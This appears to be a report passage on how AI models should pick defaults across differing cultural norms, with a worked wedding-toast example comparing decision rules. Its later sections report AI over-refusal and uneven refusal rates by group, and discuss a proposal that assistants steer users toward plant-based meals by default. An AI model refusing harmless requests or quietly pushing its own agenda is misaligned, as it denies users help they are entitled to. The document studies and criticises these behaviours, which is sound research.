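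Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios with no society named, which is close to the position of an assistant that doesn't know its user. In three models, the answers were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States a near second. But the answers were not especially close to Americans' own survey responses. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed societies by how closely their responses matched each model's answers, the United States placed between 4th and 24th. The models' default answers therefore seem to reflect an idea of American manners that Americans only partly share.

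The study doesn't establish why the estimates are poor. The models may lack the knowledge, or the prompts may not elicit it. Newer models may do better. The researchers used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to help review the manuscript but did not test them, so a developer working with a current model should repeat the comparison.

Using a model to predict the groups' reactions would be risky for now. Suppose one group would rate a teasing toast at +1 and another at −1. A model that shrinks differences to 47% of their real size might put the two groups at +0.47 and −0.47, so a toast that one group finds plainly improper would look only slightly awkward. A worst-outcome rule could then allow the toast. Doubling every estimate wouldn't fix this, because the model often misidentifies which groups are at the extremes.

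A model can still help by listing what in a response might be sensitive and by drafting alternatives for people to rate. It might also do better with groups defined by a norm than with countries. The description "people who avoid alcohol for religious reasons" includes what the group objects to, whereas the model would have to infer this for "people in Algeria". Eriksson and colleagues tested only societies, so a developer would have to check this separately.

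### OpenAI's public-input study

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge an assistant's responses. About a third lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

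Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate responses and explained the ranking. The company then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the *Model Spec*. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

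The 80% figure measures how often each person agreed with one model's reading of a document, not how often the participants agreed with each other. On a series of either-or choices, two people who each match the model 80% of the time could match each other on as few as 60%, if they disagree with the model on different questions. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading of the document.

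The average could also hide a group that often disagrees with the model. If four-fifths of the participants agreed with the model 90% of the time and the rest agreed 40% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80%. Such a group is harder to find because participants had to read English, which excludes many of the people whose norms the developer is least likely to know. The sample is also small outside the United States, with roughly 670 participants across 18 countries, or about 37 per country on average.

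Rankings also don't show how strongly participants feel. A participant may have put a response last because it was slightly dull or because it was insulting, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Rankings are enough for the modal-user rule, which depends only on the typical person's favorite, but not for the worst-outcome rules, which require comparing how badly different groups fare.

OpenAI used the answers to revise the *Model Spec*, but it concentrated on preferences that the participants broadly shared. It adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. A norm held by a tenth of the participants was unlikely to change the document this way. The company says that where participants disagreed, "no single default will satisfy everyone," and it suggests that future work could define several defaults. It has published the data,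 so developers can look for groups of participants with similar rankings.

### Testing a default by group

To test a default, a developer gives the assistant a fixed set of prompts that don't reveal the user's norms, and asks people from each norm group to judge the responses. A response fails for a rater who finds it offensive or too bland to use. Recording the two kinds of failure separately helps, because a more cautious default may offend fewer raters but be too bland for more of them.

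Suppose the failure rate is 2% in a group that makes up half of all users, 6% in a group that makes up 30%, and 30% in a group that makes up the remaining 20%. The overall rate is:

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 30% = 1% + 1.8% + 6% = 8.8%

Over two-thirds of the failures fall on a fifth of the users, for whom nearly one response in three fails. A developer who sees only the overall failure rate of 8.8% might correctly conclude that the default works for more than nine users in ten, but would miss this concentration.

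The average can also improve while results for the worst-served group get worse. If a new version cuts the largest group's failure rate from 2% to zero and raises the smallest group's from 30% to 34%, the average falls from 8.8% to 8.6%. A developer should therefore report each group's rate alongside the average, and decide in advance how large a rise in any one group would stop a release.

Detecting such a rise takes more people than developers may expect. Suppose the failure rate in one group was 5% and the developer wants to know if a new version has pushed it to 10%. The usual formula for the number of people in each sample is:

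n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.05 and 0.10. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people from that group for each version, old and new. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 for each. Averages in the Global Study of Everyday Norms typically come from 54 raters. In a group that size, a rise from 5% to 10% would mean roughly three extra failures, which could easily be chance.

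These numbers apply only when each judgment comes from a different person. Twenty ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of 20 people, because someone who dislikes one teasing toast will probably dislike the next. Showing the same people both versions usually requires fewer raters, although they may guess what the test is about and judge differently.

A random sample must be large to include enough people from a small group. To get 430 people from a group that makes up 20% of users, a developer would have to recruit about 2,150 people, or 21,500 if the group makes up 2%. Recruiting from each group deliberately is cheaper, as long as the developer weights the results by the groups' real sizes when calculating the average. The developer can identify each rater's group with a short screening test, in which raters judge a few responses that clearly divided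 the groups in earlier research.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With ten groups and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if nothing has changed. A developer can set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each group, but then needs about 730 people in each sample instead of 430. Most companies therefore have reason to test a few large or vulnerable groups properly and use interviews to study finer divisions.

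### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. They are unreliable for comparing groups, though, because dissatisfied people differ in how readily they complain. Some think it rude to complain to a stranger, some don't write the company's language well, and some don't expect anyone to act. Some users learn that a toast the assistant helped them write has gone wrong only when they give it, long after the conversation has ended, and their guests have no way to complain.

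Suppose two groups of users each receive 1,000 responses. In the first group, 2% of responses fail and half of the 20 affected users complain, which produces 10 complaints. In the second, 30% fail, but only one in 50 of the 300 affected users complains, which produces 6. A developer who relied on complaint counts would try to improve the default for the first group, which it already serves well. Jin and colleagues recorded unspoken dissatisfaction, which suggests that dissatisfied users commonly stay silent, though it doesn't show how this varies between norm groups.

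Users who leave distort the figures further. In the earlier example, if the group with the 30% failure rate stopped using the assistant, the measured failure rate would fall from 8.8% to (1% + 1.8%) ÷ 0.8, or 3.5%, without any change to the assistant. The modal user would also seem even more typical, because the people who differed most would be missing from the data. To notice this, a developer has to track how many people in each group come back, ask some of those who don't why they stopped, and keep recruiting raters who have never used the product.

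## Comparing the rules on one worked example

A developer who has estimated the size and reactions of each norm group can calculate which response each rule selects. This example uses the request for a two-minute wedding toast. All the numbers are invented, and different numbers could change which rules agree.

Half of the users who ask for a toast belong to group A. They drink, and they treat teasing as affection. Another 30% belong to group B. They avoid alcohol and find teasing unkind, but they like an informal speech. The remaining 20%, group C, also dislike drinking and teasing, and they expect the speaker to honor the older relatives. To keep the example simple, we assume the guests share the user's norms.

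The assistant can write one of four toasts. The joking toast teases the groom about his cooking and ends with champagne. The warm toast tells a kind story about the couple and doesn't mention alcohol or anyone's failings. The formal toast begins by honoring the grandparents and parents. The bare template offers only congratulations and best wishes.

Usefulness and offense each run from 0 to 10. Each cell below shows the toast's net value to that group, which is usefulness minus offense. A net value of zero means the user is as well off with the toast as without it.

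| Toast | Group A (50%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking, with drinks | 10 − 0 = 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Warm, no drinks or teasing | 6 − 0 = 6 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Formal, honoring elders | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Bare template | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

The template offends group C because it leaves out the elders. The formal toast slightly offends group A, whose members find it cold.

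In the formulas below, u(t, g) is the usefulness of toast t to group g, o(t, g) is its offense, v(t, g) is its net value, and p(g) is the group's share of users. Σ means the sum over all groups.

### What each rule selects

The template is the most cautious option, but the warm toast is more useful to every group and offends no group more than the template does. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that another one beats in this way, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), an essay on making decisions with incomplete knowledge. The warm toast would still be the better choice if the groups' sizes changed or if offense were given more weight.

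To follow the modal user, the developer finds the group with the largest p(g) and picks the toast with the largest v(t, g) for that group. Group A is the largest, so the developer picks the joking toast, which has a value of 10 for A.

The worst-case offense rule selects the toast with the smallest value of:

max over g of o(t, g)

The largest offense is 8 for the joking toast, 2 for the warm toast, 1 for the formal toast and 4 for the template, so the rule selects the formal toast, regardless of usefulness. A different criterion, maximin, selects the option with the highest minimum net value. The minimums are −6, 3, 2 and −2, in the same order, so maximin would select the warm toast.

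As a formula, with s standing for any of the four toasts, regret is:

R(t, g) = max over s of v(s, g) − v(t, g)

The best available net values are 10 for group A, 9 for group B and 10 for group C. Subtracting each toast's net values from these gives the regrets:

| Toast | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | 0 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Warm | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Formal | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
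| Template | 7 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Minimax regret selects the warm toast, narrowly ahead of the formal one. A developer can lower the largest average regret further by giving different users different toasts at random. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that a planner who follows minimax regret and can divide a population between two uncertain treatments will do so. Here, giving the warm toast to 8 users in 11 and the formal toast to the rest cuts the figure from 7 to about 5.1. This makes the assistant less predictable, since two people who typed the same request could get quite different speeches.

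For the reasonable-person standard, the example uses a cost-of-care test adapted from negligence law, under which a reasonable person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer starts with the joking toast, which takes no care at all, and considers each more careful toast in turn. The test requires a move from toast s to toast t if:

Σ p(g) × [o(s, g) − o(t, g)] > Σ p(g) × max[0, u(s, g) − u(t, g)]

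The left side is the expected offense avoided. The right side is the expected loss of usefulness, counting only the groups that lose some.

Group A loses 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 when the toast changes from joking to warm. Expected offense falls from 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.1 to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the change avoids 2.7 of offense, and the test requires it. Changing from the warm toast to the formal one would spare group C 0.4 of offense but cause group A 0.5. Total expected offense would rise by 0.1, so the test selects the warm toast.

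Expected value is not one of the four candidate rules, but it is a useful benchmark because it takes account of every number in the table:

EV(t) = Σ p(g) × v(t, g)

The weighted average for the joking toast is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6) = 3.5. The warm toast scores 6.3, the formal toast 4.8 and the template 2.0. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies how to train one model for several types of user it can't tell apart. It also arrives at the average across types as the natural way to combine their interests, and rules out looking only at the worst-off type. This result is about training, so it doesn't settle whether a heavy loss to a small group should count for more than it does in the average.

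### Which group each choice fails

| Rule | Toast selected | Group served worst | Its regret | Other groups' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious option | Template | C | 12 | A 7, B 6 |
| Modal user | Joking | C | 16 | B 10 |
| Worst-case offense | Formal | A | 8 | B 3 |
| Minimax regret, cost of care, expected value | Warm | C | 7 | A 4 |

Group C gets the lowest value of any group from three of the four toasts, but that value varies considerably. The warm toast still gives it a net value of 3, so its members get something usable, though well short of what they wanted. The joking toast gives group C −6 and group B −1, so these two groups, which make up half of all users, would be better off with no toast.

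The formal toast offends no user by more than 1 point, but half of all users get a net value of only 2 from it.

### If the groups' sizes change

Suppose group A's share, a, changes while groups B and C stay in the ratio 3 to 2. The joking toast then has an expected value of 13a − 3, and the warm toast has an expected value of 6.6 − 0.6a. The two are equal when a is 9.6 ÷ 13.6, or about 71%. Above that share, the joking toast has the higher expected value, even though it still leaves group C at −6.

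Minimax regret gives the same result, because group sizes don't enter the formula. Group C would have the same influence even if it contained one user in ten thousand. This is an advantage when the developer can't estimate group sizes, but it is hard to justify when they can.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes a version of minimax regret that could serve as a compromise. It multiplies the regret in each possible situation by a weight between 0 and 1 before finding the largest regret for each option. In the paper, the weight expresses how firmly a situation belongs on the list of possibilities, not its probability, but a developer can use group shares as weights instead. The largest weighted regret is then 3.2 for the joking toast, 2.0 for the warm toast, 4.0 for the formal toast and 3.5 for the template. The warm toast still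 wins, but the formal toast drops from second place to last because its regret falls on the largest group.

The rules switch at different points as group A grows or shrinks:

| Rule | Joking toast if A's share is | Warm toast if A's share is | Formal toast if A's share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal user | above 37.5% | below 37.5% | never |
| Cost of care | above 57% | below 57% | never |
| Share-weighted regret | above 62% | 26% to 62% | below 26% |
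| Expected value | above 71% | 20% to 71% | below 20% |
| Minimax regret | never | always | never |

The cost-of-care test switches to the majority's preference at a smaller majority than expected value does, because it ignores how useful the warm toast is to groups B and C. Group A, at 50%, is about seven points short of changing the test's result, and a small survey could easily be wrong by that much.

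A developer can allow for such errors. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compares language models using the preferences of several groups. It considers every set of group weights within some distance of the estimate and picks the option with the best worst-case result. The distance shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the number of groups. In the toast example, the warm toast has the highest expected value as long as no group's share is off by more than ten percentage points.

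How the developer draws the groups also matters. Suppose someone divides group A into champagne drinkers and beer drinkers, with 25% of users in each and identical reactions to all four toasts. Group B is now the largest group at 30%, so the modal-user rule switches from the joking toast to the warm one, although no user has changed. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023), a philosophy paper, states the relevant principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether one possible situation is split into two duplicates.

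Counting every group equally, a tempting choice when the shares are unknown, breaks the same principle. With three groups, the warm and formal toasts tie at an average of 6. If the developer splits group A in two, the warm toast leads by 6 to 5. If the developer splits group C instead, the formal toast leads by 7 to 5.25. Splitting a group doesn't affect minimax regret or the worst-case offense rule, because duplicating a group can't change a row's largest number. It doesn't affect expected value either if the developer uses real shares, because the two halves' shares add up to the original group's.

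### Which entries are hardest to know

The offense scores are probably harder to estimate than the group sizes, because people who share a culture can disagree sharply about what is proper. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers rated 9,738 responses from six models for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people rated each response, and any two of them differed by 1.00 point on average. Each of the 50 most divisive responses received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost all cases both raters gave coherent reasons. They most often disagreed about whether a response should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance or give an even-handed account. The researchers deliberately chose contentious subjects, so a wedding toast would probably divide people less. Still, group C's 8 for the joking toast could be an average that includes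 both people who would be deeply offended and people who would be amused.

Offense by omission is especially easy to underestimate because the developer has to notice that something is missing, and the earlier tests suggest that language models are a poor guide to it. Altinisik and colleagues offer some support for the template's score of 4 with group C. Raters cited excessive neutrality in 18% of their explanations for low scores given to Gemini 3.1, and in 14% for GPT-5. But those responses concerned matters such as religion and family duty, where neutrality is more provoking than in a toast.

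The wording of the question also affects the ratings. *Mind the Gesture* (2025), a study of offensive hand gestures, asked raters whether other people could see a gesture as offensive, not whether they were offended themselves. Asked that way, members of group B who don't mind champagne might still give the joking toast a high score because it could offend stricter relatives. Such scores suit a developer who wants to know the worst plausible reaction, but they would inflate an estimate of expected offense.

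A developer could collect the scores in two steps, as *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, does. Raters first mark a response as appropriate, inappropriate or unsure for a particular locale, then rate severity from 1 to 5. Raters in Bangladesh and Singapore agreed closely, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, so strong disagreement is not inevitable.

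Asking people only which of two toasts they prefer would be easier, but like OpenAI's rankings, their answers wouldn't show how strongly they prefer it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) explains that such comparisons may not reveal which response gives users the most value on average. In a vote between the joking and warm toasts, group A would choose the joking toast and groups B and C the warm one, producing a 50–50 tie. Yet the joking toast has an expected value of 3.5 and the warm one 6.3, because groups B and C lose far more from the joking toast than group A gains.

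Some rules are much more sensitive than others to small errors in the scores. If group C's offense at the warm toast were 3 instead of 2, the warm and formal toasts would tie under minimax regret, and at 4 the formal toast would win. The same score would have to rise above 9.5 to change the result under expected value. The worst-case offense rule is as sensitive as minimax regret, because it selects the formal toast only if group A's offense at that toast is 1 and not 2.

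The table may also omit a group. Dominitz and Manski suggest adding an unlabeled "residual" situation and setting limits on how badly each option could turn out in it. Suppose the developer thinks an unlisted group could have a regret of up to 9 from the warm toast and 6 from the formal one. If that group gets full weight, the largest regret becomes 9 for the warm toast and 8 for the formal toast, so the formal toast is the better choice. If it gets half weight, its regrets shrink to 4.5 and 3. The largest regrets are then 7 for the warm toast and 8 for the formal toast, so the warm toast remains the better choice.

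Concern about unknown groups is one of the better arguments for caution, but it would have to be severe to favor the template here. The template already has a regret of 12 with group C, so it could win only if an unlisted group might have a weighted regret above 12 from both the warm and formal toasts, and a lower one from the template.

### Whether offense can be compared between people

Every rule except the modal-user rule and the most cautious option assumes a point means the same thing to everyone. The worst-case offense rule compares levels, such as group A's 1 for the formal toast and group C's 2 for the warm one. Regret and expected value compare gains and losses.

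*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that equal scores mean equal offense. In one of its datasets, people from different demographic groups rated AI-generated images from 0, not harmful, to 4, completely harmful. Among Latinx and East Asian raters, higher scores corresponded less closely to violations identified by expert raters than in other groups. Yet these raters were about as good as the others at separating harmful images from harmless ones. The analysis can't show why the groups differed. They may have used the scale differently or found different things harmful.

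Approximate comparisons can still be useful. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a middle position between theories that assume precise comparisons and theories that allow none. A developer who thought comparisons were impossible could reject an outcome only if some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. That developer could discard the template but would have to treat the other three toasts as equally good.

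Suppose the developer is confident only that a point for group C is worth between half and twice as much as a point for anyone else. The warm toast has the highest expected value throughout that range, though at the upper end it leads the formal toast by 6.9 to 6.8. The minimax regret recommendation is much less stable, changing to the formal toast once group C's points are worth about 15% more than group A's.

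Measuring shortfalls as ratios avoids part of this problem. Brodkey and colleagues divide the best average value a group could get from a fixed policy by the value it actually gets. This ratio would stay the same if everyone in group C doubled all their scores. The worst ratio is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, for the warm toast and 10 ÷ 2, or 5, for the formal toast, so the warm toast wins by a wider margin than under regret. But ratios make sense only when values are positive, and both the joking toast and the template have a negative net value for at least one group.

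### If offense counts double

In the table, one point of offense cancels one point of usefulness. Someone who thinks embarrassing a family at a wedding is worse than giving a dull speech might count each point of offense twice. The largest regret then becomes 24 for the joking toast, 9 for the warm toast, 9 for the formal toast and 16 for the template. The warm and formal toasts now tie under minimax regret, and with any heavier weight on offense the formal toast wins.

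The worst-case offense rule still selects the formal toast, because doubling every offense score leaves their order unchanged. The modal-user rule's choice doesn't change either, because group A takes no offense at the joking toast. Under the cost-of-care test, the case for switching away from the joking toast grows stronger, with 5.4 points of offense avoided for 2.0 points of usefulness lost. The test would stop requiring that switch only if a point of offense counted for less than about three-quarters of a point of usefulness.

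The expected values become 0.4, 5.9, 4.3 and 1.2, and group A would have to make up about 79% of users, up from 71%, for the joking toast to overtake the others. With the original group sizes, the warm toast has the highest expected value no matter how much weight offense gets, because its expected usefulness (6.7) is the highest and its expected offense (0.4) is the lowest.

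## Choosing the most cautious option

In the worked example, the bare template was worse than the warm toast for every group. That result counts against saying as little as possible, which is only one kind of caution. An assistant can also be cautious by avoiding irreversible actions or by obeying the strictest norm that any user might hold. A developer who asks for "the safe option" could mean any of these.

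### How the three kinds of caution differ

Suppose a user's colleague, Leila, has just lost her father. The user tells an assistant with access to their email, "Reply to Leila for me," and goes into a meeting.

An assistant that says as little as possible sends only "I'm sorry for your loss." One that avoids irreversible actions writes a full letter and saves it as a draft. One that obeys the strictest norm sends a long letter immediately, because some families bury their dead within a day and expect to hear from friends before the funeral. They may also expect the letter to name the dead man and offer help.

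Sometimes no response satisfies every norm the user might hold. Some mourners expect a condolence letter to mention God, and others would resent it. Where norms only forbid things, the assistant can obey all of them, but the restrictions add up. A dinner suggestion would have to leave out meat, fish, alcohol, and the onions and garlic that many Jains avoid, though hardly anyone who asks for a dinner idea wants all of these restrictions.

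### Unequal and irreversible mistakes

The best argument for caution is that some mistakes cost far more than others. Let p be the chance that the bolder response breaks the user's norms, L the harm if it does, and c the usefulness lost if the caution turns out to be unnecessary. Caution is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If breaking the norm would be 50 times as bad as being needlessly careful, caution is the better choice whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. This supports caution in some cases but not as a general rule, because a developer who always takes the most cautious option ignores how likely a breach is (p), how bad it would be (L) and how bad needless caution would be (c).

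Irreversibility makes L larger, because nobody can correct the mistake later. It also gives a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone might develop. If the owner preserves the land this year, they can still build on it next year, after learning more about its value, but they can't undo building. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

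Suppose a user asks the assistant to email 120 guests an invitation that teases the groom. There is a 70% chance that both families enjoy teasing, in which case the email is worth 10 points if sent today or 9 if sent tomorrow. There is a 30% chance that the email insults someone, which loses 20 points. The user will read the draft tonight and knows the families well enough to say whether it would insult anyone.

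| Choice | Teasing is welcome (70%) | Teasing is unwelcome (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send today | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Never send | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show the user, then decide tomorrow | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |

Sending the email today is slightly better than never sending it, so a flat ban on teasing would be a mistake. Waiting until tomorrow for the user's answer is much better than either. Without that answer, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3 points. The answer therefore adds 6 points, and the delay subtracts 0.7.

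Sending Leila's letter now is better than waiting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the wording suits her family, and a suitable letter is worth 10 today but only 5 tomorrow, after the funeral. Unsuitable wording does 4 units of harm. Sending the letter now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6. If the assistant waits until tomorrow and the user discards the draft if it is unsuitable, the expected value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Waiting avoids an expected 0.4 of offense but loses 4.5 of usefulness. It is also irreversible here, since the delay can't be undone.

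Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't support bland responses. An assistant that writes a vague toast and ends the conversation gives up usefulness without learning anything about the user.

### Caution on behalf of others

Some advocates want assistants to be cautious about harms that nobody in the conversation will feel. One proposal is for assistants to suggest plant-based meals and low-emission travel by default, explain why, and let users opt out. Its author asked five assistants, once each, for a quick dinner idea. Four named a dish with meat or seafood, and the fifth listed several options, including one that could be made with tofu.

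The proposal relies on the same argument that one mistake is worse than the other. If factory farming is a grave wrong, each needless shrimp recipe contributes to it, while a meat-eater who gets a lentil recipe can ask for a different one. The proposal would measure moral uncertainty by how far ethicists agree. A view held by at least half would justify a hedged default, and a view held by three-quarters would justify a confident one. The proposal cites a survey in which about 60% of ethicists judged industrial meat production more bad than good, which by this standard supports only a hedged default.

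By one estimate, a plant-based default in ChatGPT alone could spare over nine million animals a year. It depends on a guess that 30% of the meals in question would change.

One objection is that this default imposes a minority's norm on everyone else. The author accepts the label "ethical paternalism" but replies that every default favors some values, and that the current ones mostly favor convenience and commercial interests. The author believes openness and an easy way to opt out protect the user's choice.

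The reply shows that no default is neutral, but not that ethicists are the right people to choose one. The opt-out also protects users less than it seems to, since many never correct an assistant. The burden on users varies too. A lentil recipe is a minor inconvenience to someone cooking for themselves, but where hosts are expected to serve meat, a meatless menu can make them look stingy. A default against flying could change a person's whole holiday.

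OpenAI also regards avoiding a polarizing topic as taking a side, because a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative." But it draws a different conclusion, that the assistant should not steer users toward its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission. An assistant that quietly left meat out of its recipes for moral reasons would probably break that rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm.

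In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects both refusing and giving a pleasant description of the square that omits the 1989 massacre. The argument against caution is strongest here, because silence helps the government that censors the subject. It applies less clearly to manners. Leaving a blessing out of a toast doesn't suppress any facts, although a religious family may feel that the assistant has taken the secular side.

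### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

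Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all." Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risk rules out every option. A developer who demanded proof that a toast couldn't offend anyone would have to reject a toast with a joke, one with a blessing, one without a blessing and a bare template. The objection is much weaker against the Rio Declaration's wording, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and takes cost into account.

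Sunstein also explains why people feel the strong principle guides them. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, worry about risks that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and overlook the side effects of precautions. Developers can make the same errors. An offensive joke seems to be the only risk because a screenshot of it may circulate for weeks, while nobody shares a screenshot of a dull toast.

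*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends weighing costs against benefits instead of following the precautionary principle. Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear* reserves precaution for potential catastrophes, according to a review in America Magazine that accuses the book of siding with industry. That exception would not cover a wedding toast, even one that goes very badly.

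### Evidence on over-refusal

The best-measured side effect of caution in AI models is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Two older benchmarks established how to test for it. XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that look dangerous on the surface. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both, along with two other datasets, to audit 21 models that anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

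| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata refused harmless requests most often and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in nine harmful requests, while Qwen did well on both measures. A developer therefore can't assume a model is safer because it refuses more.

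Leading commercial models now refuse far less often. In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model refused none of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation) and 0.34% on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% without a system prompt and 1.54% on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% on claude.ai, so a little more caution made it much safer while adding few refusals of harmless requests.

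Those figures leave out production classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block them. Anthropic has had to correct these for excessive caution too. Its August 2026 post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining an earlier model's biology classifier after defining permitted uses in more detail and consulting experts. The new version triggers on many fewer harmless requests. A commentary on the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that when the classifiers block a request, the user falls back on the older Opus model. An unnecessary block does less harm if the fallback model can handle the request well.

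Anthropic also combined results from seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the refusals were in one language, the 0.34% refusal rate on claude.ai would mean a rate of about 2.4% in that language.

Studies that separate results by group find uneven treatment, mostly in older or smaller models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall on the same dataset. When one prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to reply in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

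*VISTA* (2026) tested six models that interpret images by asking them to describe a pictured person. Qwen2-VL refused to describe 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused for at most 2.2% of people in any group.

False refusals also vary by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hate speech without the hate and found more false refusals in Spanish. Swear words appeared in over 30% of the Spanish cases for one model, but in under 8% of the French cases for every model. The paper attributes the Spanish refusals largely to oversensitivity to particular words.

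*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing manners. It tested 16 models by telling them to adopt one of 15 identities, then giving them tasks such as rating how polite or offensive a text was. On average, models refused 14.67% of the time as a Black person, 12.34% as a white person, 8.33% as a Muslim and 4.32% as a man. Because the models, not the users, had these identities, this is weak evidence of how models treat Black or Muslim users. The paper concludes that the choice of model and task matters more than identity, and that earlier work probably overestimated identity's effect.

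Refusal rates on one task may be a poor guide to those on another, so a developer of a wedding app has to test the model on wedding requests. On the offensiveness ratings, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues saw refusals fall from 76.54% in Llama-2-7B to 6.12% in Llama-3.1-8B. On Al Hasan and Biswas's dataset of hateful and harmless statements, the rate for the same two models rose from 6.62% to 8.61%.

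### Who pays for caution

Caution is worst for people whose ordinary lives a model treats as sensitive. Someone who mentions being Jewish while asking for help with a speech may get a refusal or a lecture that another user wouldn't. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks if it is OK to read erotica with his wife. OpenAI calls a reply that tells him to consider his values judgmental and unhelpful.

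People with few other sources of help also lose more from an overly cautious reply. A best man who gets a bland toast from the assistant can ask a witty sister for help instead. A recent immigrant who has to speak at a wedding may have nobody to ask, and a template of congratulations won't help them learn what the guests expect. The stakes are much higher when a user tells the assistant that they might kill themselves. OpenAI rejects a reply that expresses discomfort and changes the subject, because it wants the assistant to help such users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. A user with nobody else to talk to would probably lose the most from that reply.

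A refusal rate counts all these people equally. It also misses the evasive answers, since the pleasant description of Tiananmen Square would count as a reply.

### Where caution works and how to detect its failures

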